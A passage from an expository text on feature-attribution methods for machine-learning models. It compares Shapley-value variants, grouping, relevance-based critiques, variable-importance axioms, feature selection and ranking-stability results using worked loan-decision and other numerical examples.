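A bank can keep efficiency and still avoid the effect of copies by scoring all the age columns together. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the inputs into groups and applies the Shapley formula to the groups instead of the single inputs. With three age columns in one group and income in another, age scores 2 and income scores 1. Adding a fourth age column to the age group does not change these scores.

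Grouping inputs also reduces computing time. Jullum and colleagues report that putting 50 inputs into five groups reduces it by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

One could instead compute the single scores and add them up. In the loan example this also gives 3 × 0.67 = 2. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Otherwise they can differ, as in the coin example with four f1 columns, where the single scores of f1 add up to 0.59, while scoring the columns as a group gives the original 0.65.

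Scoring inputs in groups also helps with differences between models. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that marginal and conditional scores for groups are equal when the groups are independent. Banks A, B and C therefore all get 2 for age and 1 for income with either value function.

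The Owen value divides a group's credit among its columns, so each column still gets its own score. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes it as the Shapley value applied in two stages, first between the groups and then within them. Equivalently, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it averages each column's marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group are consecutive.

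The three age columns and income have 24 possible orders, and 12 of them keep the age columns together. In each of these 12, the first age column adds 2 and the other two add nothing. Each age column comes first among the three in a third of these orders, so each gets 0.67, and income gets 1.

These are the same scores as before, so income still outranks each individual age column under the Owen value. The Owen value only keeps the copies from changing the scores of inputs outside the group. In the coin example with four f1 columns in a group, f2 and f3 stay at 0.15 instead of rising to 0.18, and each f1 column gets 0.16. A fifth f1 column would reduce each one's score to 0.13. The bank should therefore report the age group's total of 2 and treat how it is divided among the columns as secondary.

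### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs either by meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can help.

Grouping by meaning is easy to explain to an applicant, but it can hide the input that matters. One of their examples, a model that predicts purchases, has a group called customer details that contains gender, age and occupation. A high score for such a group in a loan decision would not show whether the bank had relied on age. Grouping by meaning also doesn't guarantee that redundant inputs end up together. If years as a customer is in a different group from age, the two groups will still split the credit for the information those inputs share.

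Grouping inputs by dependence deals with that directly. Miroshnikov and colleagues merge inputs step by step, starting with those that share the most information. Their measure also detects curved relationships, so it would connect X and X², a link that correlation misses. Someone still has to decide when to stop merging. If age and income are moderately correlated, a strict threshold keeps them apart, while a loose one puts every input in the loan example into a single group with a score of 3, which doesn't show how much each input contributed.

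*Shapley Sets* (2023) instead groups inputs that cannot be separated in the value function. With the conditional value function, it groups the age columns because together they are worth 2 rather than 4. With the marginal value function, model A is a plain sum, so every input stays separate. The grouping therefore depends on which value function was chosen beforehand.

Grouping inputs can also change the scores of inputs outside the group. Suppose a model returns 90 if a patient has fever, chills and a cough, and 0 otherwise. With a healthy patient as the baseline, each symptom has a Shapley value of 30. If an analyst groups fever with chills because they usually occur together, the group and the cough each get 45. The Owen value then gives 22.5 each to fever and chills, so the cough appears twice as important as either, although all three affect the output in the same way.

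Because of this, a bank could choose its groups to make age look less important, much as it could by adding copies. As with causal orders, the remedy is to settle on the groups before calculating any scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues also extend their method to groups within groups, which would let an auditor see the score for a broad category, such as customer details, and then the score for age within it.

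## Does a high score pick out the inputs that matter most?

A bank might report an applicant's highest-scoring inputs as the main reasons for its decision. Whether they are depends on what "matter most" means, and researchers use at least three meanings:

- A small change to the input would change this model's output more than the same change to any other input.
- The input belongs to a minimal set that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take.
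- Without the input, predictions of the outcome in the world would get worse.

Even in model A, 2·X1 + X3, whether age (X1) or income (X3) matters more depends on what "matters" means. Age has more influence on the output, because raising X1 changes it twice as much as raising X3 by the same amount. The two tie as parts of a guarantee, because both are needed to guarantee an output of exactly 3. Income ranks higher as something the bank needs to collect, because the bank could drop age and refit the model without loss, but could not do the same with income.

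### Small changes to an input

An applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Model A gives her income a marginal score of 1, which suggests that it would. But suppose the bank had this model instead:

f = 2·X1 + X3 + 1 − X3²

Income is standardised, so X3² averages 1 and the two extra terms together average 0 over the population. They also cancel at X3 = 1. Our usual applicant therefore gets the same prediction of 3 and the same marginal scores of (2, 0, 1). But if her income increases to 1.1, model A's prediction rises to 3.1, while the new model's falls to 2.89.

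*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of failure is general. For any method that satisfies completeness (another name for efficiency) and linearity, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily provide.

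Suppose somebody sees the income score of 1 for one of the two models above and answers "a rise would help" with probability p. The answer is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for the other model. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, just as they would for somebody who ignored the score and guessed by flipping a coin. The same argument applies to Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as the baseline, if the income term is 3·X3 − 2·X3².

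Linear models are too rigid for this argument. Their income score, β(x − μ), reveals the sign of β for anyone whose income is not average. The argument works for any richer class whose models can change near the applicant and offset that change elsewhere.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that scores are misleading for most of the models that banks train, although Bilodeau and colleagues report that the theorem applies to neural networks on real data. It also doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since in both models an income of 1 raises the prediction by 1 compared with a random income. But the applicant was asking how the prediction would change if her income were slightly higher.

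Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which they prove can do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In this example, two runs are enough, one at an income of 1 and one at 1.1. They also ask whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, which a developer could check by running the classifier on the same images with and without the mark. But the two income runs don't show how the model behaves at an income of 2, and a question about many inputs changing together could take a very large number of runs.

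*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failure on complex models is not very surprising. It presents a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that score groups.

### Sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction

Suppose another bank uses a rule with three yes-or-no inputs. It approves existing customers if they have savings, and new customers if they have a guarantor. All eight combinations of answers are equally common.

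*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) judges importance by logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input makes it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Take two existing customers who both have a guarantor. Ann has savings and gets approved (1), and Beth has none and gets refused (0). The expected outputs are:

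| Known inputs | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| customer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| guarantor | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| customer, savings | 1 | 0 |
| customer, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings, guarantor | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

Ann has two minimal sufficient sets. Being a customer with savings guarantees approval, and so does having both savings and a guarantor, because she would then be approved as either kind of customer. All three inputs are therefore relevant. Beth's only minimal sufficient set is being a customer without savings, so her guarantor is irrelevant.

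The Shapley values disagree with this in both cases:

| Input | Ann's score | Relevant for Ann? | Beth's score | Relevant for Beth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0 | Yes | −1/4 | Yes |
| Savings | 3/8 | Yes | −3/8 | Yes |
| Guarantor | 1/8 | Yes | 1/8 | No |

Ann's status as a customer scores 0 because its effects cancel. Learning that she is a customer raises the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1 if we already know about her savings, but lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only about her guarantor.

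The example comes from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, but the original doesn't involve a bank. Both failures can also occur in a single case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) states that for every even number of inputs from four upwards, some yes-or-no model has a case where this happens.

An irrelevant input can even get the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree that returns 1 when input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. When all four inputs are 0, it returns 0. The zeros in inputs 2 to 4 guarantee this, so input 1 makes no difference. Yet input 1 scores 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each. Knowing that input 1 is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, so it counts as evidence for 1 even though the actual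 output is 0.

They then checked every yes-or-no function of four inputs except the two constant ones. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the second follows from their counts:

| Failure | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input scores above or below 0 | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outscores a relevant one in size | 61.7% | 10.0% |
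| A relevant input scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score in size | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The serious failures are much rarer per case than per function, because each function has 16 cases where one can occur. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike any model a bank would fit.

### Is this a refutation?

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models. A natural reply is that a Shapley value describes how much an input shifts the expected output, while relevance is about certainty. The dummy axiom does not apply to Beth's guarantor, because the guarantor would improve her chances if we did not know that she was already a customer.

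Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and argue that an irrelevant input should still have no importance. They support this with adversarial examples, which are cases altered so that the prediction changes. An input is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal change that alters the prediction. Beth could get approved by acquiring savings or by applying as a new customer, and neither involves changing her guarantor.

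That makes relevance easier to understand, but it follows from the definition, so it is hardly independent evidence. It also leaves out that applying as a new customer would work for Beth only because she has a guarantor. The examples do show that an input with a Shapley value of 0 may still have made a difference, and that an input with a large value may not have decided the case.

### Changing the value function

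Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, no longer blame the Shapley formula. They keep it and replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

An input then scores only in orders where adding it completes a sufficient set. Ann's scores become 1/6 for being a customer, 2/3 for savings and 1/6 for the guarantor. Beth's become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. An input provably scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

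Their example has two binary inputs. The model returns 1 whenever input 1 is 1. Otherwise it returns −0.5 or 1.5, depending on input 2. When both inputs are 1, the ordinary Shapley values are 0 for input 1 and 0.25 for input 2, although input 1 alone guarantees the output. With the new value function, they are 1 for input 1 and 0 for input 2.

But the new scores don't reflect the size of an effect. For model A, guaranteeing an output of exactly 3 requires both age (X1) and income (X3), so each gets 1/2. They would still tie if the coefficient of income were 0.001. Létoffé and colleagues let the user treat nearly equal outputs as the same, which helps with tiny effects but makes the scores depend on the chosen tolerance. Sufficiency also has to hold for every combination of inputs, including combinations that no applicant could have.

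The new scores are also harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuit, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. To reduce the computation, they run the ordinary SHAP program on a model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did.

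This shortcut would not help Ann or Beth. For a model that already answers yes or no, asking whether the answer stays the same can change only the signs of the scores. Ann's status as a customer would still get 0, and Beth's guarantor would get −1/8.

### An input that only removes noise

Scientists usually care less about the model than about the outcome it predicts. Suppose a scale shows a person's weight including clothes, and we also know the weight of the clothes. Measure everything from its average, and let z be body weight and d the weight of the clothes, which are independent:

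x1 = z + d, x2 = d, y = z

The best model is x1 − x2, which gives y exactly. So x2 gets a coefficient of −1, even though the weight of someone's clothes is unrelated to their body weight. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor, because it suppresses the noise in another input. The earache in the smoking example was also a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014, and Wilming and colleagues later studied how it affects a range of explanation methods.

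If z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the marginal scores are 3 and −2. If z and d are also normally distributed with variance 1, the expected output is 1.5 given only x1 = 3, and 0 given only x2 = 2. The conditional scores are then 1.25 and −0.25, so the suppressor, x2, gets a nonzero score under both methods.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many other methods that assign importance to suppressors, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP, counterfactual explanations and shuffling an input's values. For linear models, slope-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's coefficients, which are 1 and −1 here.

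Whether the credit is an error depends on the conclusion someone draws from it:

- If a doctor concludes that heavy clothes are a sign of low body weight, that is an error.
- If an engineer concludes that a wrong figure for the clothes would spoil the prediction, that is correct. Adding 1 to x2 lowers the output by 1.
- If a clinic concludes that it should keep recording the clothes, that is also correct, since the reading on the scale predicts less well without them.

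To rule out the doctor's error, Wilming and colleagues define an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. But this definition also excludes inputs that matter only in combination, such as the two coins that determine an outcome only together.

### When should importance be zero?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a single requirement, which they call the minimal axiom. An input's importance must be 0 exactly when the input is independent of the outcome given all the other inputs, so an input matters if it adds information about the outcome that the others lack.

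The minimal axiom contradicts Wilming's condition. Clothes have no association with body weight, so Wilming's condition gives them a score of 0. But once we know the reading on the scale, knowing the clothes helps us a great deal in predicting body weight, so the minimal axiom requires a nonzero score. It also requires a nonzero score for each coin.

The conditional Shapley value fails the axiom because it credits an input that is merely correlated with a useful one. Removing an input and refitting the model satisfies the axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that shuffling also satisfies it in theory, because the best possible predictor ignores any input that adds nothing. A model fitted to limited data may not ignore such an input completely, although their experiments with several kinds of model suggest that it mostly does.

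The minimal axiom is close to one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's, which depends only on whether the expected outcome varies with the input. The two agree if the difference between the outcome and its expected value is independent noise. They differ if an input affects only the spread of the outcome. Suppose repayments average the same for salaried and self-employed borrowers but vary more for the self-employed. Type of employment then carries information about repayment but doesn't affect the expected repayment, so only the minimal axiom requires it to count.

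Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not require an input's importance to be unaffected by its correlation with other inputs. When predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Somebody who wants to know what each input adds may want both to score lower because of this overlap, while somebody who only wants useful predictors may not. The minimal axiom allows either choice because it only determines which inputs score 0.

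Age and birthdate would both get 0, as they do when scored by removal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others. They suggest removing copies beforehand or keeping one representative of each group.

### Choosing inputs by their scores

People often decide which inputs to keep by computing Shapley values as importance scores and taking the highest few. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) gives simple examples in which this goes wrong.

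In one example, three passengers live along a taxi route, with fares of 3, 7 and 10 to their homes. A group pays the fare to its furthest home. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a fair way to split the bill. But if the passengers are inputs and the fare is predictive power, the third input alone achieves the full 10, and the other two add nothing to it. They get positive scores because they would be useful if the third were missing.

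In another example, input 1 is worth nothing alone, but adding it to input 2, input 3 or both gives the maximum of 10. Inputs 2 and 3 are worth 7 each, and also 7 together. The Shapley values are 2 for input 1 and 4 for each of the others. Keeping inputs 2 and 3, which have the highest Shapley values, gives 7, whereas keeping input 1 with either of them gives 10.

A redundant input can also get the highest score. In one of their simulations, the outcome is the sum of three independent inputs plus noise, and a fourth input, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise. Each input in the sum and each noise term has a variance of 4. Z adds no information about the outcome once the other three inputs are known. But if v(S) is the variance explained by a set of inputs S, the Shapley values are 4.08 for Z and 2.64 for each of the others. Keeping the three highest-scoring inputs would replace one of the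 inputs in the sum with Z and explain 10 units of variance, instead of the 12 explained by the three inputs in the sum.

Fryer and colleagues trace these problems to the axioms. Symmetry gives two near-copies nearly the same score, although a selected set needs only one of them. Efficiency makes the scores add up to the value of the full set, which may not be the set we want to select. For example, if v includes a penalty for using many inputs, a smaller set can have a higher value than the full one.

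Selecting inputs by Shapley values can still work. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested two global Shapley measures on artificial data with known relevant inputs. SAGE divides a model's predictive performance among its inputs, and Shapley effects divide the variation in its output. With boosted trees and 200 cases of the rarer class per input, both measures usually found exactly the right six inputs. Ranking inputs by the average size of their SHAP scores rarely did.

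With half as many cases of the rarer class, all three almost never found the right six inputs. The study used only four artificial datasets, and Wallsberger and colleagues say correlated inputs still need testing. Correlation makes Z rank first in Fryer's simulation.

### Taking the smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, design a score specifically for selection. Their example is a chain in which each variable equals the one before it plus new noise with variance 1:

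X1 → X2 → X3 → Y

X1 also has a variance of 1. Only X3 is necessary, because the other two affect Y only through it. Alone, the inputs explain 1, 2 and 3 units of variance, and a set explains as much as its best member, as in the taxi example. The contributions are:

| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
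| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap scores an input by its smallest contribution across contexts instead of its average, so an input must contribute in every context to count. MCI uses the largest contribution, so contributing in one context is enough.

The minimum gives the right answer under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which says that an input that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. An input's minimum is then 0 exactly when it adds nothing to the set of all the other inputs, as the minimal axiom requires. They derive the condition by assuming that the outcome does not cause any of the inputs and that no effects cancel out by coincidence.

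Suppressors violate the condition when a cause is hidden. If body weight is not among the inputs, the weight of the clothes explains none of the variance alone but adds half of it once the scale reading is known. Its minimum contribution is 0, so MinShap would discard it and lose that half. MinShap would also discard both coins and both age columns, since each adds nothing in at least one order.

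With real data, the program fits models along a random sample of orders and keeps an input if its smallest estimated contribution is more than about 2.4 standard errors above 0, the threshold at the 5% level. Sampling more orders makes the program less likely to keep a useless input but more likely to reject a useful one by chance.

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated problems with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases. They repeated each problem 100 times, using boosted trees and 50 orderings of the inputs. They compared MinShap with LOCO, which removes an input and refits the model, the lasso, and GCM, which tests whether an input and the outcome are still correlated after subtracting what the other inputs predict about each. MinShap was more accurate overall. LOCO kept too many inputs, GCM kept too few, and the lasso did fairly well only on the problem closest to linear.

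They also measured how much the selected inputs overlapped between repetitions, where 1 means the same selection every time:

| Problem | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO on repeated subsamples | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

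The lasso made the same selection every time on two problems where its accuracy was low, so a stable selection can be consistently wrong. The column for repeated subsamples comes from running LOCO on many random halves of the data and keeping the inputs it selected at least 80% of the time. This brought LOCO's accuracy close to MinShap's on three of the four problems, though it took much longer. Much of MinShap's advantage over plain LOCO may therefore come from combining many fits rather than from taking the minimum.

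## Can a method have all these properties at once?

Some pairs of these properties conflict. For example, scores that stay the same when someone adds a copy of an input cannot also add up to the prediction. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim a broader conflict that concerns only how a method ranks the inputs. They state that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated.

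### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Each of these words has a special meaning here. Suppose every model f has a global score for each input, such as the average size of its SHAP values. A ranking is then:

- Faithful to f if it puts input j above input k whenever j has the higher score in f.
- Stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- Complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair.

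"Complete" is therefore unrelated to the efficiency axiom, which is also called completeness. "Faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model well. Stability is judged across different models, so a method can give identical results every time it explains one model and still be unstable.

The proof needs one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a correlated group, some model must score the first higher and another must score the second higher. The argument is then:

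1. Take two such inputs, j and k. Model f scores j higher and model f' scores k higher.
2. Suppose that some ranking is faithful to every model, stable and complete. Since it is complete, it puts one of the two first, say j.
3. Since it is stable, it also puts j first for f'.
4. Since it is faithful to f', it must put k first, which contradicts step 3.

If the ranking had put k first in step 2, the same contradiction would arise with f. For example, the average sizes of the scores for age, birthdate and income are about (1.6, 0, 0.8) at bank A and (0, 1.6, 0.8) at bank C, so no single ranking is right for both.

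### How much does the theorem rule out?

The contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions, because one fixed ranking cannot match two models whose rankings differ. Caraker and colleagues concede this in an appendix, where they call their version "trivially impossible" compared with Arrow's theorem on voting.

Their definition of the Rashomon property doesn't require the two models to be equally accurate. The contradiction also doesn't require correlated inputs. For example, the models 2·age + income and age + 2·income rank their inputs in opposite orders even if age and income are independent. The theorem therefore matters only to the extent that models people would actually train rank the inputs in different orders.

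Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that they will. Suppose two inputs play the same role in the data, so that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged. If a model scores one of them higher, swapping the two columns before they reach the model gives a new model with the same average error and the two scores swapped. Models A and C are related in this way. If the training program treats all columns alike and never produces an exact tie, each order will occur in half of all training runs.

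The condition that rules out ties can fail. For example, ridge regression on two identical age columns always gives model B, in which the columns tie. Caraker and colleagues describe their argument for ruling out ties as informal.

The symmetry argument doesn't use correlation either. If the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise and the two inputs are independent, models fitted to fresh samples will still rank each input first half the time. So Caraker and colleagues are wrong to list zero correlation as a way out. What correlation does is make it harder to rank inputs that are not equally important. In a linear regression on n cases with noise variance σ², the difference between the estimated coefficients of two standardised inputs has a variance of about

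2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

Suppose the true coefficients are 1.1 and 1, the noise variance is 1 and there are 1,000 cases:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the wrong input first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 41% |

With 100,000 cases, the chance at a correlation of 0.9 would be practically zero. More data therefore solves the problem for inputs that differ in importance, but not for inputs that are exactly equal in importance.

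The results on real data agree with this. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on measurements of breast tumours. The largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but a larger difference in importance, swapped in only 2%. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

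Swaps like these can change the reasons a bank gives. In a simulation with five correlated sources of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the refusal.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues examined 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection, to find out how common unstable rankings are. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds, using random samples of 80% of the rows and columns. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values on up to 500 cases.

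A pair of inputs counted as unstable if their correlation was above 0.5 and at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about their order. A dataset counted as unstable if it had at least one such pair. By this definition, 52 datasets were unstable, or 68% (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

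In the survey, 68% of datasets had at least one unstable pair of inputs, though both inputs in such a pair may have little effect on the predictions. Caraker and colleagues introduce this result by saying that the most important input changes in 68% of datasets, which the survey didn't measure.

They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. If each model has probability p of giving the less common order, the chance that the survey flags the pair is:

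| p | Chance of flagging the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% |
| 0.10 | 32% |
| 0.15 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 97% |

(The paper gives the survey's power as 32% in some places and 60% in others. These are the figures for p = 0.10 and p = 0.15.)

The true share could be higher or lower than 68%, because the survey would miss many unstable pairs but also flag some stable ones. For example, a pair with p = 0.05 is stable by the survey's 10% standard, but the survey flags it 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%. Some of the rise with the number of inputs may therefore come from having more pairs to check.

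When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns, every XGBoost model gave the same ranking whatever its seed. This supports the earlier suspicion that the perfect agreement between XGBoost models in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* came from comparing identical models.

### How lopsided are the scores of one boosted model?

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequally a single boosted model will treat two inputs that matter equally. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and once the first tree has used X1, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of X2 is new information. They assume that the trees then use the two inputs in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ², and that an input's score is proportional to the number of splits on it. The ratio of the scores is then

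1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, 100 splits would divide into about 84 and 16, a ratio of 5.26. They compared this with the split counts of real boosted models on simulated data:

| Depth of each tree | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Predicted | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At ρ = 0.9, the prediction is two to four times too high. One reason is that a single split captures only part of an input's variance, at best 2/π (about 64%) for a normally distributed input, so splitting on either column can still improve later trees. Multiplying ρ² by this share lowers the prediction at ρ = 0.9 to 2.07, close to the 1.99 measured for trees with one split. The correction doesn't work for deep trees. At depth 10, the ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance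 must have another cause.

The second assumption is also only approximate. In the tumour data, the score per split varied between inputs by about 35% of its mean for trees of depth 1 and 66% for trees of depth 6.

The lasso can keep more than one input from a correlated group. They wrongly claim that it always keeps exactly one, which would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. For example, if two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 1 each, then with plenty of data and the same penalty of 0.02 as in the earlier loan example, the lasso keeps both, with coefficients of about 0.993.

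### What the machine-checked proofs certify

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. They translated its theory into Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof, and 305 theorems and lemmas passed. They also found two contradictions in their original assumptions while translating it.

Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The split counts of boosted trees are among these assumptions, so Lean certifies the ratio of 5.26 as a correct deduction even though real trees give ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. The central theorem is less vulnerable to this problem because it assumes only that some models rank inputs in opposite orders.

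The checker doesn't cover the surrounding prose either. Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved no method can have both completeness and linearity, but Shapley values have both.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently and averages their global scores. If half the models are like A and half are like C, each age column gets an average of 0.8. The two columns tie, so the ranking is no longer complete.

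Income also scores 0.8, so it now ties with both age columns, although age has twice the effect of income in every model. With three age columns, income would rank first. DASH therefore has the same weakness as the conditional Shapley value when a dataset contains duplicate columns. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting a total for each correlated group, which here would restore age's score of 1.6.

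An exact tie also requires equal numbers of the two kinds of model. With 25 models, the numbers can't be equal, so one age column must rank first. A rerun would reverse the order half the time, as with an odd number of sampled orders. Averaging alone therefore doesn't make the order stable, and DASH needs a statistical test to decide when to call two inputs tied.

If one input really does matter more on average, enough models will reveal it. Let Δ be the gap between the two inputs' expected scores, and σ the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. To get the order wrong in at most 5% of averages, one needs about

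M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The measured results were:

| Models in the average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the order flips | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The 0% flip rate probably makes the method look more stable than it is, because there were only 50 models to choose from, so every average of 50 would be the same. Caraker and colleagues also say that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but in their own comparison with other methods on simulated data, it fell from 16–19% to 3–4%.

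*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, gives some further support for averaging. It reports that training models independently largely removes boosting's arbitrary preference for one input in linear problems with highly correlated inputs, and was also the most effective remedy in nonlinear problems. Its version of DASH restricts the inputs each model can use and selects models that differ from each other.

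Averaging improves stability only if the models differ. Caraker and colleagues print a short program that changes only the random seed and leaves XGBoost's other settings at their defaults. Because those defaults don't sample rows or columns, the program would train 25 identical models, and their average would be no more stable than a single model.

A more basic drawback is that the average describes a training procedure, not the one model that refused the applicant. At bank A, the average would wrongly suggest that correcting her birthdate record could help. For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend also looking at that model's own scores, with a warning that they may change after retraining. The same advice seems right for explaining a refusal.

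The average scores may not match those of any accurate linear model. Suppose half the training runs give 12·X1 − 10·X2 + X3 and the other half give the same model with the age columns swapped. The average sizes of the scores are about (8.8, 8.8, 0.8). A linear model with these scores would need each age coefficient to be 11 or −11, and two such coefficients cannot add up to the 2 that accurate predictions require.

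### Other ways out

A method can also keep a stable and complete ranking by giving up faithfulness. For example, a bank could always list birthdate before age. If the two matter equally on average, this order will be wrong for about half of all models.

Using scores that are the same for all the models avoids the conflict. If birthdate is the original and age the copy, the asymmetric Shapley values for models A, B and C are all 0 for age, 2 for birthdate and 1 for income. Ranking birthdate first, income second and age last is then faithful to the scores, complete, and the same for all three models. But model A doesn't use birthdate, so a ranking can be "faithful" in this sense and still put first a feature the model ignores. The scores could also still differ between models that make different predictions for real applicants.

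Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help when two inputs have equal effects. This is true of correlated inputs whose scores can differ, but exact copies always get equal scores under the conditional value function. Their experiment used the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which computes marginal scores, so, as they acknowledge, it is not a definitive test of conditional scores.

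### One case or the whole dataset

Harel and colleagues prove two conflicts between different kinds of explanation, the first between local and global scores. A bank would confuse people if it said that age was crucial overall but irrelevant to every applicant. Harel and colleagues therefore require the global value of each set of inputs to be the average of its local values, and the global score of each input to be the average of its local scores.

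Shapley values meet this requirement, because the formula adds and subtracts the values in fixed proportions. Averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. MCI, which scores an input by its largest contribution, does not. Take two inputs and two cases:

| Known inputs | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| input 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| input 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
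| both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In case 1, input 1 contributes most when input 2 is already known, and in case 2 it contributes most on its own. Its largest contribution is 1 in both cases, so its local scores average 1. But with the averaged values it adds 0.5 in either context, so its global score is 0.5. For input 2, the local scores average 1.5 and the global score is 1. (The paper's version of this calculation contains arithmetic slips, but the conflict is real.)

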